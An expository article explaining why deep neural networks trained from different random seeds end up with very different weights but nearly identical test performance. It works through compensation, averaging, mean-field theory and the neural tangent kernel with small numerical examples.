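# Why deep neural networks with very different weights can perform almost identically

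## Weights, training runs and what it means to perform the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training is the procedure that sets these weights from examples. A deep network computes its output in many successive stages. Deep networks label photographs, translate text and write computer code, and the large ones have billions of weights.

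Training a network twice on the same data, from two different random starting points, usually produces two sets of weights with no obvious similarity and almost equal test scores. This seems odd at first sight because training changes only the weights, so whatever the network has learned must be in them. The terms needed to discuss this are easiest to learn on a network small enough to work out by hand.

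### A network with six weights

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output. Between them sit two neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Here that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two neurons:

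f(x₁, x₂) = v₁ · max(0, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) + v₂ · max(0, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The six numbers a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, v₁ and v₂ are the weights. The two neurons take the same inputs and together form a layer. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. A deep network stacks many layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

If a = (1, −1), b = (−1, 1) and v = (1, 1), this network computes the absolute difference between its inputs. For inputs 3 and 1, the first neuron gives 2, the second gives 0, and the total is 2.

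Now suppose that nobody knows those values and there are only examples to learn from, one of which is that inputs 3 and 1 should give 2. Let training start from a = (0.5, −0.5), b = (−0.5, 0.5) and v = (1, 1). The output is then 1, which is too low. A loss function measures the error as a single number, and here the squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1. Gradient descent works out how fast the loss would change if each weight alone changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small multiple of its rate. The rates are −6 for a₁, −2 for a₂ and −2 for v₁, and zero for the other three weights, because the second neuron is inactive on this example. If the multiple is 0.01, a₁ goes to 0.56, a₂ to −0.48 and v₁ to 1.02. The output rises to 1.22 and the loss falls to 0.60.

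Real training repeats this step thousands or millions of times, each time on a small batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The loss is often different too. A network that chooses among options, such as the possible next words of a text, assigns a probability to each option, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right one, averaged over examples. Because the network should also work on new examples, researchers measure its loss or accuracy (the share of right answers) on a test set that they don't use in training.

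The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. A computer draws both from a random-number generator, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. Everything else (the network's design, the data, the step size, the length of training) makes up the recipe. The basic experiment in this field is to run the same recipe twice with different seeds.

### Weight space

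The network's six weights can be treated as coordinates in a six-dimensional space, called its weight space. The setting above that computes the absolute difference is the point (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1). Every possible setting is a point in this space, and a training run is a path from one point to another. The distance between two settings is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. It is often useful to look at the angle between the arrows from the origin to the two points as well. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the arrows have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

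In a space with very many axes, two random arrows are almost always nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them depends on a sum of products, one per weight. For independent random weights centered on zero, each product is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the sum cancels. The cosine typically has a size of about 1/√D for D weights, which is 0.4 for six weights and 0.0001 for a hundred million. If both arrows have length r, their tips are therefore about √2 · r apart by the Pythagorean theorem, or 1.41 times their length. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports this ratio for the starting weights of Pythia-160M, a small public language model, and those of versions of it with other seeds.

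Two training runs start with weights about as far apart as two random draws would be expected to be, and training on the same data generally does not bring them together.

### Far apart, with almost the same score

The weights of networks started from different seeds remain roughly at right angles to each other after training. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks, which are 18-layer image classifiers, trained from different seeds on the same ten classes of small pictures. The cosine between the two networks' weights, measured layer by layer, lay between −0.011 and 0.039. The spread of the weights in each layer was also much the same from seed to seed, so the trained networks lie at similar distances from the origin. An accidental control came from someone else's published training script,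 which left the seed at a default of 1, so that two runs shared their starting weights and differed only in the random distortions of the training pictures. Those two runs ended with cosines between 0.45 and 0.98, while a third run with a new seed had cosines near zero with the first.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They used eight seeds, which makes 28 pairs of networks. The networks in a pair ended on average 532.9 apart in weight space. Spread evenly, that is a difference of only about 0.05 per weight, but it adds up to a large distance because there are so many weights. Yet all the networks reached a loss of roughly 3.2 on held-out text, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 4% out of some 50,000 candidates.

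The settings in between are much worse. When Speck and Shepard moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's, the loss rose to about 8.1 before falling again. The barrier is the height of this peak above the average loss at the two ends, and it averaged 4.9. The eight networks therefore do not all sit in one wide basin where any blend of two good settings is also good.

Training runs can diverge even from the same random start. Speck and Shepard reran each seed but replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, the altered run's weights were about 1.4 from the original's. By the end they were 235 away, which is 44% of the distance between seeds. Inserting a passage about a real musician or one about an invented musician made a difference of 0.0004 to the final held-out loss, too little to distinguish from chance. In *The Butterfly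 Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both on the same sequence of batches until they reached similar performance. Early in training, a slight change to a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) recounts a much-quoted test by Picard (2021) of how much accuracy varies with the random seed. Over 50 seeds of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best seed beat the worst by 0.5 points, or 250 of the 50,000 test pictures. Researchers treat a gain of that size on ImageNet as a real improvement when they compare methods, but it is tiny compared with the difference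 in the weights.

However, the spread between training runs depends on what is measured. The same 2026 paper studies certified robustness, roughly the share of test inputs around which a checking program can prove that no small change to the input alters the answer. The standard deviation of this score over just ten seeds was 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. The spread also depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random starting weights. A well-tuned standard recipe reached 94.2% test accuracy whatever the starting size. Plain SGD with a small step fitted more than 99.5% of the training pictures at every starting size, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights down to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes over the data left this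 spread essentially unchanged.

The puzzle therefore concerns weights found by good training rather than arbitrary ones. Running one good training recipe with two random seeds, which draw starting weights from the same distribution, produces two sets of trained weights about as far apart as two random draws. Their ordinary test scores differ by a fraction of a percent.

### Four kinds of sameness

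"Performs the same" can mean several things, and much confusion about this puzzle comes from sliding between them. From weakest to strongest:

1. Same score: the two networks have equal accuracy, or equal average loss, on a test set.
2. Same predictions on the test inputs: they give the same answer to every single item in that set.
3. Same function: they give the same output for every possible input, in which case they are functionally equivalent.
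4. Same weights: they are the same point in weight space.

Anything on the list guarantees whatever stands above it. Nothing on it guarantees what stands below.

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a test can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of it. Suppose the test has 100 pictures, so that each classifier makes ten mistakes. If they give the same wrong labels to the same ten pictures, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on twenty different pictures, they disagree on those twenty. They can't disagree on more, because at least one classifier must be wrong wherever they disagree, and there are only twenty mistakes in total. If the mistakes were independent, the classifiers would disagree on 18% of the pictures or slightly more. In general, two classifiers with the same accuracy p, where p is at least one half, can disagree on at most a fraction 2(1 − p) of inputs, which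 is 2% when both are 99% accurate.

Real networks with similar scores do give different outputs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained eight language models that were identical except for the seed, then averaged their outputs. The best loss for a single model of this size, 300 million weights, was 3.57, while the eight together had a loss of 3.32. Averaging would not have changed the loss if all eight had produced the same output for each text.

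Two networks that agree on a test set may still differ on inputs outside it. Suppose one copy of the six-weight network computes the absolute difference, as before, and a second copy is identical except that v₂ = 0, which switches off the second neuron. The two give exactly the same output whenever x₁ is larger than x₂, so even a million test items of that kind would not reveal the difference. But for inputs 1 and 3, the first copy gives 2 and the second gives 0. Classifiers can also differ on test inputs where their predictions agree, because the prediction is normally just the most probable label, and one network may give that label a probability of 51% where another gives it 99%.

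Finally, networks with different weights can compute the same function. Swapping the two neurons in the small network gives a = (−1, 1) and b = (1, −1). The output is a sum, so the order of the neurons does not affect it, and the function is exactly the same for every input. The weights move from (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1), a distance of 4, though each point is only 2.45 from the origin. A change to the weights that leaves the function exactly the same is called a symmetry. Large networks have an enormous number of symmetries, and some of the distance of 532.9 between the GPT-2 runs must come just from neurons being in a different order.

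Networks that are only approximately equivalent can have weights just as far apart. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) studies adapters, small trainable add-ons to a larger network, used here to predict brain scans. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine of 0.026 and were 1.396 times their own length apart, just short of the √2 expected for perpendicular changes of equal length. Yet their effects on the predictions, measured through a common output layer, correlated at 0.934. Each adapter's weight change is the product of two matrices, one of which starts out random and hardly moves in training, so the changes from two seeds are nearly perpendicular whatever the adapters have learned. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two networks do different things.

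### What could explain it

There are four explanations to examine, and several may hold at once for the same pair of networks. Compensation means that changes in several weights cancel, leaving the output unchanged. Averaging can happen without such coordinated changes. If an output is the cumulative effect of very many weights, and changing any one of them alters it about as little as changing another, the chance differences between two runs mostly cancel in the sum. Symmetry means that the two networks are, wholly or partly, the same function written in different ways. Averaging over test items concerns only the score, which adds up thousands of separate answers, so two networks can get different items wrong and still have the same total.

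## The argument from many similarly relevant weights

Compensation and averaging both depend on how many weights a network has, and people often combine them into one argument. The argument is that the output adds up an enormous number of small contributions, so no single weight matters much, and therefore many different settings of the weights work equally well. That last step requires a separate premise, because it does not follow from the unimportance of each individual weight.

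### Three premises and two conclusions

The full argument has three premises:

1. The output is a sum of very many contributions.
2. No contribution is much larger than the others.
3. The contributions can compensate for one another, or they share a common signal.

If many weights are similarly relevant to a network's output, changing a single weight hardly affects it, and two very different settings of the weights can give nearly the same output.

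A deep network is not literally a sum of its weights, because weights in different layers multiply one another and the sums pass through nonlinear functions. But every neuron adds up its inputs, and the output layer adds up the neurons below it. The effects of small changes also add up. If gᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with weight i, and Δwᵢ is a small change to that weight, then the output of a network with N weights changes by

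Δf ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + … + g_NΔw_N

The size of gᵢ measures the relevance of weight i. Applied to weights, premise 2 means that no gᵢ is much larger than the others. This is an empirical claim, and it is false in some networks, where a handful of weights have a much larger gᵢ than the rest.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that a single weight hardly matters. Suppose an output is the sum of a million contributions of 1 each. Deleting one changes the total by 0.0001%. If each contribution is +1 or −1 at random, most cancel and the total is typically around 1,000 in magnitude, the square root of a million. One contribution is then about 0.1% of the total, which is still small.

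But premises 1 and 2 do not show that very different settings give the same output. Doubling all million contributions doubles the total, although each change would be harmless on its own. Redrawing every +1 and −1 gives a total unrelated to the old one. The argument therefore needs premise 3, because something has to stop a million harmless changes from adding up to a harmful one. Under compensation, training fits the changes to one another so that they cancel. Under averaging, every contribution contains a little of the same signal, so the signal accumulates while the individual differences mostly cancel.

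### Where the argument appears in the literature

The idea that no single part of a neural network is essential goes back at least to John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). The paper describes a network of many simple, equivalent neurons that recovers a whole memory from a large enough fragment of it. The network's collective properties are only weakly sensitive to the failure of individual components.

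In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued that a network can store a new item without wiping out the old ones by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. Suppose that 10,000 weights each move by a small amount δ in the direction that helps the new item. The total help is 10,000δ, which they called a "conspiracy effect". For an unrelated item, some of the same changes help and others hinder, so the total is typically around 100δ. They were comparing items within one network rather than two separately trained networks, though they mentioned in passing that other sets of weights can reach the same performance.

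Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022) formalized premise 2 as an assumption in *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks is an Emerging Property*. They treat each hidden neuron, together with the weights attached to it, as a small model. The network's output is the sum of n of these sub-models, divided by a scaling factor of about √n. They assume that, for any input, the median sub-model's output is at least some fixed fraction of the largest one's. If that fraction is a tenth and there are 10,000 sub-models, at least 5,000 of them have outputs at least a tenth as large as the largest, so the largest makes up at most 0.2% of the sum of the outputs' absolute values.

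From this they proved that the output is almost a linear function of the weights within any fixed distance R of a starting point. The nonlinear part of the change in output is at most βR²/(2√n), where n is the number of neurons and β limits how sharply each sub-model can curve. With 100 times as many neurons, the bound is ten times smaller. The theorem does not imply that separately trained networks agree, because it covers a region of fixed radius, while the distance between two random starts grows with the number of weights.

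*Hyper-Representations* (2024), a study of learning from large collections of trained networks, comes closest to the conclusion that networks with very different weights can perform almost identically. It explains this by compensation, attributing the ability of significantly different weights to produce the same output to excess capacity, meaning that a network has more weights than its task requires.

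### Compensation

Let an output be the sum of four weights. The settings (2, 2, 2, 2) and (5, 1, 1, 1) both give 8, because the increase of 3 in the first weight cancels the three decreases of 1. Requiring the sum to be 8 gives one equation in four unknowns, so the weights can move in three independent directions without changing the output.

In general, N weights under M independent constraints have N − M free directions. This is exact when the output is linear in the weights. For a nonlinear network, it holds for small changes around a solution, and the solutions form a curved surface.

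Each training example further constrains the weights. Suppose each weight multiplies its own input before the sum, so that the example above has inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and output 8. If a second example requires inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) to give 2, then the weights (5, 1, 1, 1) no longer work, but (2, 4, 1, 1) do. The weights can still vary in two independent directions. Four independent examples would fix all four weights.

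An image classifier with ten million weights that has to produce ten particular numbers for each of 50,000 pictures must meet 500,000 constraints, or one for every twenty weights. At least 9.5 million directions in weight space stay free. Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 language models, by contrast, had about twenty tokens of training text for every weight. If every token imposed an independent constraint that the network had to meet exactly, no directions would be free. Any freedom must come from constraints that overlap or that the network can miss slightly, and finding it requires measuring how sensitive the output is to combinations of weights.

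Two training runs can reach compensating settings even though nothing arranges the cancellation in advance. In the earlier example, the output is the sum of four weights, and here the target is 8. The sum rises equally fast with every weight, so gradient descent moves all four by the same amount. From a start of (2, 1, 0, 1), which totals 4, training adds 1 to each weight and ends at (3, 2, 1, 2). From (4, −1, 2, 0), which totals 5, it adds 0.75 to each and ends at (4.75, −0.25, 2.75, 0.75). Both runs give exactly 8. The settings were 3.61 apart at the start and are 3.57 apart at the end, because training removed only the part of the difference that affected the output. Real networks can similarly start far apart, stay far apart and still reach the same score.

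The example also shows that distance between weights is a poor guide to performance. *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) hypothesized that networks with similar accuracy tend to have similar weights, and vice versa. In the four-weight sum, the two trained settings are 3.57 apart and give the same output. The setting (3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5) is only 1 away from (3, 2, 1, 2) but gives 10 instead of 8.

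Compensation guarantees agreement only where the training data constrain the output. The inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) were not in either run's training data, and for them the two weight settings give 3 and 4.75.

### Averaging

The mathematics of averaging comes from psychology, where researchers have long combined test scores into a single number and debated how to weight them. The key result is a theorem that the statistician S. S. Wilks proved in 1938 in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, describes it as showing that with enough intercorrelated variables, virtually any combination of them gives the same prediction. Wainer lists two conditions: higher values of each variable must go with higher values of the outcome, and the variables must be positively correlated with each other. *In Top-Down Decisions,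 Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes that when employers pick people from the top of a ranking, the choice of weights hardly matters because the order stays almost the same.

How nearly the same depends on the number of variables and on how correlated they are. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be standardized variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every pair have correlation c. Form two sums with different weights:

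A = a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ and B = b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ

Draw all the weights independently from a distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The covariance of A and B has one term for every pair of variables. A variable paired with itself contributes aᵢbᵢ, and two different variables contribute c·aᵢbⱼ. Collecting the terms gives

cov(A, B) = (1 − c)·Σaᵢbᵢ + c·(Σaᵢ)(Σbᵢ)

var(A) = (1 − c)·Σaᵢ² + c·(Σaᵢ)²

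and var(B) has the same form as var(A). When n is large, Σaᵢbᵢ is about nm², Σaᵢ² is about n(m² + s²), and Σaᵢ and Σbᵢ are each about nm. Dividing the covariance by the variance, which is about the same for both sums, gives their correlation:

r = [(1 − c) + cn]m² / [(1 − c)(m² + s²) + cnm²]

The spread of the weights, s, appears only in a term that does not grow with n. The part the two sums share does grow with n, so for large n it is much larger than the difference between them.

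The table below uses m = 1 and s = 0.5, so weights of 0.5 and 1.5 are both ordinary. The third column gives the share of cases in which one sum is above its average and the other is below, which is arccos(r)/π if the two sums are jointly normal.

| Number of variables | r when c = 0.3 | Opposite sides when c = 0.3 | r when c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.955 | 9.6% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 3.4% | 0.8 |
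| 1,000 | 0.9994 | 1.1% | 0.8 |

If 1,000 variables share a modest common correlation, two quite different weightings of them are practically interchangeable. If the variables are uncorrelated, the correlation r between the two weighted sums is m²/(m² + s²), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the weights. Here r is 0.8 however many variables there are, and the two sums fall on opposite sides of their averages in about a fifth of cases. Having many variables is therefore not enough to make the weights unimportant. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, derived the same expression for the squared correlation between a weighted sum and a sum with equal weights.

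### Equal weights and random weights

Wainer's own theorem concerns the expected loss from replacing every weight with 0.5 when k standardized, uncorrelated predictors have best weights spread uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75. An error of γ in one weight reduces the share of the outcome's variance explained by γ², and these losses add up because the predictors are uncorrelated. The errors are spread uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, so the average of γ² is 0.25²/3 = 1/48 and the expected loss is k/48. Wainer printed k/96 because the integral in his proof leaves out the uniform density of 2. Rozeboom notes that Laughlin corrected the theorem in a 1978 comment.

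More seriously, Rozeboom also found that no more than three predictors can satisfy Wainer's premises. With uncorrelated, standardized predictors, the squares of the best weights add up to the share of variance that the predictors explain, which cannot exceed 1. If the weights vary around an average of 0.5, their squares average more than 0.25, so the squares of four weights would add up to more than 1.

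Measuring the fraction of the explained variance that equal weights keep avoids this problem. For weights spread as Wainer assumed, that fraction is 0.25/(0.25 + 1/48) = 12/13, or about 92%. This is a good result for such a crude method, but adding predictors doesn't change it.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this on real data. For each of several prediction tasks, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had drawn 10,000 sets of random weights, with the signs fixed so that every variable moved the prediction in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for the random weights (on average), equal weights, and the best possible weights for the same data.

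| Prediction | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 test scores | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois graduate students' first-year grades, from 10 measures | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students, from 3 measures | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses, from 3 features | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

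Dawes says such problems have a "flat maximum", because weights near the best ones give almost the same output. His data support this only roughly. The correlation formula implies that the random-weights figure divided by the equal-weights figure should be about the square root of r, the correlation between two random weightings of the same variables. That ratio runs from 0.81 to 0.88 in the four tasks, so r should be only about 0.66 to 0.78. Two random weightings are therefore similar but far from interchangeable, as one would expect with three to eleven variables.

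Even the best weights also do badly on most of these tasks. A correlation of 0.54 leaves 71% of the variance unexplained, and the accuracy lost by using crude weights is small by comparison. The same loss would matter much more in a network that gets nearly every answer right.

### Mixed signs and several signals

Dawes notes that if X and Y are uncorrelated, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. He adds that outputs are insensitive to changes in the weights only if the signs stay the same. For example, X + Y and X − Y have a correlation of zero.

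The sign condition corresponds to the requirement, in the formula for r, that the mean weight m not be zero. If the weights average zero, the sums Σaᵢ and Σbᵢ no longer settle near a common value, and each is as likely to be negative as positive. The same is then true of the correlation between A and B, however many variables are added. Rozeboom makes the same point with the ratio s/m, which becomes arbitrarily large as m approaches zero.

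Concentration of measure is a much more general version of averaging. Talagrand (1996), in *A new look at independence*, called it a far-reaching generalization of the classical inequalities for sums of independent variables. In a remark quoted in *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella* (2019), he said that a random variable is "essentially constant" if it depends smoothly on many independent ones and not too much on any of them. For example, changing one of 10,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1 moves their average by at most 0.0001. By McDiarmid's inequality, the chance that the average lies 0.03 or more from its expected value is therefore less than one in 30 million.

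Premises 1 and 2 are still not enough, because the "constant" here is the expected value, which is useful only if it differs in the right way from one input to another. The contributions therefore have to share a signal. If they have an expected value of zero and a network divides their sum by √n, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, one contribution can move the output by about 1/√n instead of 1/n. The same inequality then gives the same bound for every n, and the output doesn't get closer to its expected value as n grows. Independence is also a problem, because it holds for random starting weights, but training fits all the weights to the same data and to each other.

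A positive average correlation is not always enough either. Suppose that half of a large set of variables carry one signal, X, and the other half carry an unrelated signal, Y. If one weighting systematically favors the first half two to one and another favors the second half two to one, the results are in effect 2X + Y and X + 2Y. Their correlation stays near 0.80 even with millions of variables, because random differences between weights average out within each half but a systematic preference for one half does not. Rozeboom analyzed the general case and found that the worst loss depends on how strong the second signal is relative to the first. For ordinary tests, where the items have at least moderately similar content, he concluded that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort".

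### What a network averages

A trained network's weights have mixed signs and typically average close to zero, so they cannot simply replace the aᵢ in Wilks's setting, with the network's inputs as the variables. A better candidate for the variable is a neuron's signed contribution to an output, which is its activity multiplied by its outgoing weight. Liu and colleagues also treat this contribution as a sub-model.

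Wainer asked the analyst to point every variable in the right direction. In a network, training can do this by setting the signs of the outgoing weights. For example, if an output should be high for dogs and low for cats, a neuron that responds to dogs pushes it the right way with a positive outgoing weight, and a neuron that responds to cats does so with a negative one.

Two separately trained networks have different neurons, so their outputs are not two weightings of the same variables. They are sums of different variables. Suppose that each network has n neurons, that every contribution has variance 1 across inputs, and that any two contributions, whether from the same network or not, have correlation c. The correlation between the two outputs is then

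r = cn / [(1 − c) + cn]

With c = 0.01, this expression equals 0.50 for 100 neurons, 0.91 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 10,000. A signal too weak to notice in any single neuron can therefore make two wide networks agree almost perfectly. If c is zero, the outputs are uncorrelated at any width. Test theorists call this expression the alpha coefficient and have long used it to estimate a test's reliability, which is in effect how well the test would agree with another one with different but similar questions.

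Whether neurons share a signal in this way is an empirical question. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) found in *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* that some units in networks with many more weights than they need become repeats of one another, which is the strongest form of sharing. But neurons can also handle different inputs. The six-weight network that computes the absolute difference between x₁ and x₂ has one neuron for the case where x₁ is larger and another for the case where x₂ is larger. If x₁ − x₂ has a normal distribution centered on zero, the two contributions have a correlation of −0.47. Neither neuron can replace the other, so switching one off makes half the answers wrong.

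### From "no single weight matters" to "the weights do not matter"

Being able to change any one weight without harm doesn't mean that all of them can be changed together. The weights can therefore be collectively important even if each one is dispensable.

Hinton and colleagues tested the effects of removing a unit and of adding noise to the connections in one small network. It had 30 input units for the letters of a word, 20 intermediate units and 30 output units for features of the word's meaning, and it learned to give the right meanings for 20 words 99.9% of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests (1.4%), spread over several words. In 83 of these errors, it produced exactly the meaning of another word. When they added noise to every connection of the intermediate units, accuracy fell much further, from 99.3% to 64.3%.

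They then retrained the damaged network, and it recovered much faster than it had originally learned from the same level of performance. Its performance improved even on some words left out of the retraining. So two settings of the weights can both score 64.3% and still be very different, because one of them is a slightly damaged copy of a good solution.

The formula for Δf shows that when many weights are equally relevant, each one is dispensable, but small, coordinated changes to all of them can have a large effect. Suppose there are a million weights, with every gᵢ of size g, and each weight moves by a small amount ε. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the output typically changes by around 1,000·gε. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the output, the change is 1,000,000·gε, a thousand times as large. Gradient descent makes coordinated changes of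 this kind.

Although many settings of the weights are good, most are not. Infinitely many settings of four weights add up to exactly 8, but they fill only a three-dimensional space, so a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being one of them. Real networks allow some tolerance, but the good region is still small. Even a blend of two good settings can lose most of what each network learned. A language model that gives all of some 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8. Between Speck and Shepard's networks the loss peaks at 8.1, which is closer to 10.8 than to the trained networks' 3.2.

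## Averaging in wide networks

Averaging is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer, because its output is a mean over neurons:

f(x) = [φ(x; θ₁) + φ(x; θ₂) + … + φ(x; θ_N)] / N

Here N is the width, θᵢ stands for all the weights attached to neuron i, and φ(x; θᵢ) is that neuron's contribution to the output for input x. The six-weight network has this form with N = 2 if we double its outgoing weights to offset the division by N.

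Suppose that two networks each average the contributions of N neurons, drawn independently from the same distribution, and that for some input the contributions have mean μ and standard deviation 1. Each output typically lies about 1/√N from μ, and the two outputs differ by about √(2/N), which is 0.14 for 100 neurons and 0.014 for 10,000. The distance between the networks' weights, however, grows in proportion to √N. If every neuron has ten weights with standard deviation 1, the networks are about 45 apart in weight space at N = 100 and about 447 apart at N = 10,000.

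The mean μ depends on the input and is the common signal that the third premise of the argument requires. Before training, the outgoing weights usually center on zero, so μ is zero for every input and the two networks agree only in that both produce outputs near zero. For their agreement to be useful, training has to turn both sets of neurons into draws from the same, better distribution. It isn't obvious that training does this, because it fits the neurons to one another, which could destroy their independence.

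### The mean-field limit

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions training does keep the neurons nearly independent. They started from the average squared error, which for this kind of network is

loss = E[y²] + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

where y is the right answer. V(θ) is minus the average product of y and the neuron's contribution, so it is low for neurons that push the output the right way. U is the average product of two neurons' contributions, so it is high for neurons that do the same job. The loss therefore depends only on which weight settings occur among the neurons and how often, in other words on their distribution.

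Stochastic gradient descent updates each neuron based on its own weights and the network's current error, so the other neurons affect it only through that error. In a wide network, the output is close to its average over the distribution of neurons, whichever neurons the seed draws, so each neuron moves almost as it would in an infinitely wide network. Physicists call an average influence that replaces many separate ones a "mean field." Neurons that start independent stay nearly independent, and their distribution follows a differential equation that depends on the starting distribution, the data distribution and the step sizes, but not the seed. Two runs of the same recipe therefore end with two samples of neurons from the same distribution.

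The theorem requires the following conditions:

- The starting neurons are independent draws from one distribution.
- Training uses each example only once.
- The targets and the neurons' outputs are bounded, and V and U vary smoothly.
- The width N is much larger than D, the number of weights per neuron, and the step size is much smaller than 1/D.

With small enough steps, the error of the approximation is then roughly √(D/N) times a factor that grows exponentially with training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size), so the guarantee is useful only where training converges quickly. The boundedness assumption also excludes the common function max(0, z). *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) later extended the result to unbounded functions and showed that the required width need not grow with D.

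In one test, the 2018 paper used 800 neurons to separate two clouds of points with the same center and different spreads. Throughout training, histograms of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors closely matched the equation's predictions. Another test used an activation function that first falls and then rises. Training led to a low loss from one size of starting weights and a high loss from another, and the equation predicted both outcomes. So the mean-field result explains why different seeds give similar results within one recipe, but it doesn't imply that every recipe works. Das and colleagues' networks are a practical example, since their accuracy under plain SGD depended on the size of the starting weights.

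### How tiny changes add up

In the mean-field limit, every neuron's weights can change a lot during training. In another wide-network limit, the weights barely change, but the function the network computes still changes substantially.

If there are again a million equally relevant weights, and both the rate gᵢ and the size of each move are 0.001, then moving one weight shifts the output by 0.000001. Moving all the weights at random shifts it by about 0.001, while moving them all along the gradient shifts it by 1.

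The coordinated move is also short, with a length of √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1. If the weights have a typical size of 1, the network lies 1,000 from the origin, so the move changes its weights by 0.1%. A network started from another seed is about 1,414 away. Both networks can learn the task with moves of length 1 and remain almost exactly as far apart as they began.

Moving the weights to correct the output for one input also changes the output for other inputs. If gᵢ(x) is the rate at which the output for x changes with weight i, the size of this side effect depends on

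K(x, x′) = g₁(x)g₁(x′) + g₂(x)g₂(x′) + …

A gradient step that raises the output for x′ by some amount changes the output for x by K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′) times that amount. The individual rates gᵢ differ from seed to seed, but K is a sum of very many of their products, so the differences average out. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the variances of its starting weights and offsets. They also proved that K stays constant during training in this limit. The activity of each hidden neuron changes less during training as the layers widen, but the neurons' combined change stays large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning.

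Because K is constant, a very wide network trains like a linear model, in line with the theorem of Liu and colleagues. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 pictures of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and measured how far the weights moved. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers, where n is the width.

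### Why an identical kernel does not give identical predictions

In this limit, networks that all learn with the same K still end up computing different functions, because each network's final function depends partly on the random function it computed before training.

Suppose two networks are trained on a single input with target 2, and raising either network's output on that input by 1 raises its output on a certain test input by 0.8. Before training, network A outputs 0.5 on the training input and 0.1 on the test input, while network B outputs −0.3 and 0.4. Training raises A's output on the training input by 1.5, so its test output rises by 1.2, to 1.3. B's output on the training input rises by 2.3, so its test output rises by 1.84, to 2.24. Both networks now fit the training data exactly, but their test outputs differ by 0.94.

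More width doesn't remove this difference. The kernel limit requires dividing the sum of the contributions by √N instead of N, so the random contributions before training add up to an output of about the same size at any width. Lee and colleagues derived the distribution of the trained predictions over seeds, and its variance does not vanish as the width grows. The variance would vanish if every network started with an output of zero for every input. In the example, both networks would then give 1.6 for the test input.

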